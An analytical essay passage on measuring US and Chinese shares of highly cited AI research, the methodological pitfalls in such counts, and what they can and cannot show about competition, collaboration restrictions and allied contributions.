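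A newspaper article, *China publishes 1% more of most-cited scientific papers on AI than others* (Shukla, 2023), also reported that Chinese papers outnumbered American ones by two to one in the top 1 percent of AI research in 2022. The article appeared in January 2023, so if the figure refers to papers published in 2022, they had at most a year to collect citations, and a ranking that early can change a lot.

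Nobody can test the forecast on its original data anymore, because Microsoft closed its index in 2021. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the ratio of China-authored to U.S.-authored highly cited (top 1%)* (2021) asked the public to predict the same ratio over three years. Its administrators had to void the question because the dataset was no longer available from 2022.

### Counts up to 2025

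More recent counts mostly use OpenAlex, the open index that succeeded Microsoft's. Hung's *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* uses fractional counting on data downloaded in late 2025 and early 2026. In its count, China's share of all AI papers rose from 20.6 percent in 2020 to 35.9 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 18.5 to 12.0 percent.

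Hung also compared high-impact papers, defined as the quarter of AI papers with the most citations per year since publication. In 2025 China had about 48 percent of them and the United States 13 to 14 percent. These are shares of the output of 11 countries and the European Union, not of the whole world. France, Germany and Spain count twice, on their own and within the European Union. The top-quarter cut-off is also very loose, which tends to favour China.

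The size of China's lead in Hung's figures is uncertain for other reasons too. OpenAlex has institutional affiliations for only about 51 percent of AI publications, and the figures for 2025 are provisional. In the same data, Chinese papers from 2025 average about 38 citations each and American ones 15. Both figures seem far too high for papers that were about a year old at most, so something may be wrong with the citation data for that year. China's lead in the number of papers, which doesn't depend on those citations, is much more certain.

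Missing affiliations can also make two counts look more different than they are. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also used OpenAlex, but it gave China only 17.8 percent of AI publications in 2024, while Hung gave it 33.1 percent. Papers with no known country made up 39.3 percent of the AI Index's total. Leaving them out raises China's share to about 29 percent and the American share from 7.3 to 12 percent, which removes most of the disagreement. The rest may come from the AI Index's use of full counting, its own classifier, and its restriction to English-language papers.

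The AI Index also listed the 100 most cited AI papers of each year, with full credit to every country involved:

| Year of publication | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 64 | 33 |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 |
| 2024 | 46 | 41 |

At this selective level, the United States was still ahead in 2024, but its lead had shrunk from 31 papers to 5. China gained 8 papers while the United States lost 18, so China's rise explains only part of the change. Companies contributed 17 of the 100 papers in 2021 and 6 in 2024, even though they released most of the notable new AI models. Some of the American decline may therefore reflect companies publishing less of their best work.

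A lead of 5 papers in 100 could easily disappear. Australia's count rose from 2 papers to 14 in one year, and the list can change as newer papers gain citations. The AI Index also counts Hong Kong separately from China, with 15 papers in 2024. If at least six of those had no co-author in mainland China, adding Hong Kong to China's total would put China ahead. The Allen Institute for AI counted Hong Kong as part of China, while Hung counted only the mainland.

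### What to check in a count

CSET advises analysts to publish their sources and methods, and to test keyword searches on a set of papers already known to belong to the subject. It treats its own counts as one piece of evidence and not as a verdict on who is winning an "AI race". A reader of someone else's count should check:

- **The comparison group.** The top 10 percent of AI papers is a much smaller group than the AI papers in the top 10 percent of computer science.
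- **The subject mix.** A definition of AI that takes in more computer vision will usually favour China.
- **Joint papers.** The rule for papers with European or other partners can matter more than the rule for US-Chinese ones.
- **Unknown countries.** Find out how many papers have no known country, and whether the percentages include them.
- **Hong Kong.** In a close comparison it can decide which country leads.
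- **Time for citations.** Rankings of papers less than two or three years old are likely to change.
- **Comparisons between studies.** If two counts differ in several of these ways, the gap between them doesn't measure a change in the world.

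## What the numbers can support in arguments about US-China competition

Few policy documents demonstrably use the brief itself. The clearest case is a footnote in Lizka Vaintrob's overview of AI development in different countries, on the blog of BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. Vaintrob asks whether the United States and its allies are far enough ahead to regulate AI even if that slows them down, and concludes that many factors point to an advantage. She writes in the main text that the United States produces most of the top publications, but reports in the footnote that China reached parity in 2019.

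Those two statements don't fit together well, because the American share of highly cited papers in 2019 was 39 percent, which isn't a majority. Vaintrob has better evidence in the American lead among the 100 most cited papers of 2022, a much more selective group. Her footnote also repeats the description of the brief's papers as the top 5 percent of AI publications, but they were about the top 13 percent. The reading list *AI governance & China* includes her overview among four readings for a one-hour introduction, so some people probably know the brief's result only secondhand.

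Testimony to Congress and its commissions has included similar counts from other sources. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, his testimony to a Senate committee, Ding (2023) said that the National Security Commission on AI had cited shares of breakthrough papers when it warned that China might overtake the United States. Dohmen (2025) told the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission that institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences had more than doubled their highly cited papers in science and engineering between 2012 and 2022.

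*Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power*, by the think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that America is in a race. Its evidence includes China's growing share of the 100 most cited AI papers, though the United States still had more of those papers than China in 2024.

### Can China produce influential AI research?

This is the easiest claim to defend, because citations and conference papers only have to track influence roughly, and China gained on both measures.

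The claim still matters in the dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of doing this on a large scale. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the practice is serious but argues that it can improve a model only so far. As evidence of real innovation in China, it cites Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as innovative, and says that Chinese researchers made up as much as half of the total at the NeurIPS conference in 2022. That figure may include Chinese researchers who work abroad. If so, it isn't comparable with the brief's 31 percent for 2019, which is based on affiliation.

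The best objection to a claim of parity is that China has contributed far fewer of the results that experts single out. Vaintrob reviewed 22 breakthroughs of 2022 selected by the AI Index's steering committee and credited 13 to the United States, 5 to Britain, 1 to China and 3 to international teams. The list is short and covers one year, and some entries, such as the release of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, are closer to product news than research, but China's one entry is still very far from parity with the United States' 13.

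Some of the older landmarks are harder to assign to one country, because a Chinese affiliation can refer to an American company's laboratory in China. ResNet, a neural network design that became standard in computer vision, came from Microsoft Research Asia, and Vaintrob credits it to both countries.

The brief is strong evidence against the claim that China produces many AI papers but few with high impact, though it is much less useful for predicting where the next advance as important as the transformer will come from.

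### From papers to leadership in AI

Anyone who concludes from paper counts that China leads in AI itself, or soon will, is making two doubtful assumptions, that published research leads to better AI systems and that a country with better systems will use them.

CSET describes research as one input to innovation, and warns that paper counts are especially incomplete in areas dominated by companies or militaries, which publish less. When it judges a country's overall position, it also looks at patents, investment, companies' capabilities and market shares. None of the counts include classified military work, so they can't show which country has the better military AI.

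AI developers also need more than research ideas. In the CSET brief *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, Imbrie, Kania and Laskai (2020) name three building blocks of AI: chips, data and algorithms. Papers are relevant mostly to algorithms. Imbrie and colleagues expected advances in algorithms to give neither country a lasting advantage, because the field was fairly open and anyone could use a published method. That argument was stronger in 2020, when the leading companies published more of their best work.

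Company research looked different from the national totals. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) ranked Huawei fourth and Tencent sixth among companies by number of publications, but every Chinese company except SenseTime received far fewer citations per author than Google and Microsoft did. The study also missed a large part of Chinese AI research because its database covered mainly traditional academic venues. OpenAI publishes so few papers that it adds little to a national count, yet Vaintrob reports that almost 40 percent of its papers had reached the yearly lists of the 100 most cited.

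The performance of each country's models is better evidence of its standing in AI than its number of highly cited papers. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That gap existed even though the two countries were at parity in highly cited papers in 2019, which suggests that parity in papers did not mean parity in AI.

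Seven months is also a much shorter gap than some experts expected. Ding told the Senate in 2023 that China trailed "years, not months" in large language models, and that the American lead should endure. The number of important new models from each country has converged too:

| Year | United States | China | US models per Chinese model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 16 | 3 | 5.3 |
| 2023 | 61 | 15 | 4.1 |
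| 2025 | 50 | 30 | 1.7 |

The first row comes from Vaintrob, the second from Omaar's (2024) *How Innovative Is China in AI?*, and the third from ITIF. The total jumped from 2022 to 2023, so the criteria for an important model may have changed between rows. That makes the ratios safer to compare than the totals. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index as evidence of a narrow American lead at the frontier.

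Papers may still be a good early sign of where a country is heading. Universities that do influential research also train the people who later build commercial systems, and those people take years to reach companies. Omaar notes, for example, that faculty or alumni of Tsinghua University in Beijing founded four of China's leading AI start-ups: Zhipu, Baichuan, Moonshot and MiniMax. On this view, the seven-month gap reflects research strength from some years ago, and China's position should keep improving.

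China's growing presence at leading AI conferences fits that view. Growth within China looks like a likelier main cause of the recent increase than researchers leaving the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, traced 100 leading researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American institutions and 10 had left for Chinese ones. More recent arrivals may behave differently.

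Anyone who argues that China will soon lead also has to account for chips, because talent cannot quickly make up for a shortage of them. American companies still dominate the production of and market for advanced AI chips, according to ChinaFile. Chinese AI companies routinely acknowledge that they are short of computing power.

Ding's main objection concerns the second step, from having a technology to using it. He distinguishes innovation capacity, the ability to produce new advances, from diffusion capacity, the ability to spread them through an economy. The Soviet Union was strong in innovation but weak in diffusion, so analysts who looked at its science overestimated its prospects. Ding thinks paper counts lead people to overestimate China's prospects in the same way.

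To measure the difference, he sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into the two types and averaged each country's world rank:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Average rank on diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 |

The two countries rank about 2 places apart on innovation and 20 on diffusion. These gaps depend on how Ding sorted the indicators, which don't directly measure the use of AI. His evidence on AI education relates more directly to AI. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had 159 universities with at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China. This suggests that China's research strength was concentrated in relatively few universities, which could make it harder to train AI engineers across the country.

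Newer evidence on adoption is less favourable to Ding. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) reports that most Chinese laboratories release their models openly and charge far less than foreign competitors. Developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, more than of any other model family. The derivatives mostly reflect which models developers worldwide choose to build on, whereas Ding was concerned with ordinary Chinese businesses. China's factories and small firms could still be slow to adopt AI even if its open models are the world's most popular. But the figures make it hard to treat China as generally weak at spreading AI.

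Ding also limits his argument to economic growth and says it has less bearing on military power. A military may need only a few advanced systems, so a country that is slow to spread AI through its economy could still be a dangerous opponent.

### What restrictions on joint research would cost

Joint US-Chinese papers are far more common among highly cited AI papers than among AI papers in general. Opponents of restrictions on collaboration take this as a sign that both countries would lose if it stopped. That follows only if working together improves the research and the researchers couldn't do equally good work with other partners.

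*China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* tried to better estimate the effect of collaboration by comparing joint work with matched work that each country did without the other. The joint work had more impact. Matching is better than comparing raw averages, but it can account only for differences the researchers could measure, and the promise of a team's idea is hard to measure. A stronger test would use a sudden change in visa or funding rules that stopped some teams from collaborating but not others, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

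Ending US-Chinese collaboration would affect a large amount of research. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at Carnegie, said in ChinaTalk's *AI's Regulatory Future* that there were almost five times as many US-Chinese collaborations as collaborations between the next largest pair of countries. This is compatible with the finding that the two countries collaborate less than their size would predict, because they are so much larger than the others. The US would also lose more than China, because by 2021 joint papers made up a larger share of its highly cited AI papers than of China's.

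Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* argues that cutting scientific ties would deprive the United States of access to frontier research and a way to judge how advanced China is. This argument doesn't depend on joint papers being better. Americans can read Chinese papers without helping to write them, but papers leave out a lot of practical knowledge, such as which approaches failed, and Ding notes that countries find it hard to absorb foreign innovations without that knowledge.

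Supporters of restrictions worry about the same knowledge flowing the other way, to China. Brookings' *Can democracies cooperate with China on AI research?* describes how China joined the international research network through co-authorship and American companies' laboratories in China. Science|Business' *US report urges democratic countries to clamp down on AI research links*, which covers the Brookings report, quotes the judgment that "business as usual with China is unsustainable" and mentions surveillance and the loss of America's technological edge as dangers. According to the *China x AI Reference List* (2025), the Brookings report recommends handling cooperation according to risk, allowing some projects and stopping others.

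Citation counts are little use for separating sensitive joint research from the rest. A joint paper on recognising people across street cameras and one on making models less biased each add one to the total, though a government might reasonably treat them very differently. The counts can show that a general ban on collaboration would affect a lot of influential work, but not whether a ban on a few sensitive topics would do more good than harm.

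The United States might lose more than joint papers if restrictions made Chinese researchers less willing to work there. The 100 researchers the Carnegie Endowment traced made up 15 percent of its sample of 675. Most of their papers would count as American under the brief's rules, whether or not anyone in China was a co-author.

### How much allies add

CSET reports that the United States and China together publish about 65 percent of highly cited AI research. Adding their separate shares for 2019 gives 77 percent, but that counts the joint papers twice. Subtracting them once gives a figure close to CSET's:

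8,000 + 7,900 − 1,900 = 14,000 papers, or 67 percent of 20,800

About 6,800 papers had neither an American nor a Chinese affiliation. Perhaps 1,700 of these had no known country, so about 5,100 came from identifiable institutions elsewhere. CSET names the European Union and the other Five Eyes countries (Canada, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, which share intelligence with the United States) as significant contributors. If even half of the 5,100 papers had an author in one of those countries, the United States and its allies would have had about 10,500 papers, compared with China's 7,900.

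Adding allies' papers to the US total therefore turns a tie with China into a clear lead, at least in 2019. But full counting inflates the total for any large group of countries. A paper by nine authors in Beijing and one in Melbourne adds a whole paper to the allied total as well as to China's. Each country added to the group brings in more such papers, and a fractional count would make the allied lead smaller.

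Adding allies' papers to the US total doesn't by itself show a US advantage over China, because a result published in Toronto is as available in Beijing as in Boston. The combined total would give the United States an advantage only if allies shared something with it that China can't get, such as skilled people, unpublished methods or equipment.

The argument that allies tip the balance in US-China competition has stronger support in chips than in citations. Vaintrob notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and that Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 90 percent of the most advanced chips. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands account for 90 percent of global sales of chipmaking equipment, and the Dutch and Japanese governments have announced export controls of their own.

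Allied research matters more directly for research security, the effort to keep sensitive knowledge from reaching a rival's military. If the United States alone restricts joint work on a topic, Chinese groups may find similar expertise in Europe. Science|Business reported in 2023 that the Center for Research Security and Integrity, an American think tank, had called German oversight of collaborations with China "wholly inadequate". Roughly a third of highly cited AI papers come from outside both countries, so Chinese researchers would have many other possible partners.
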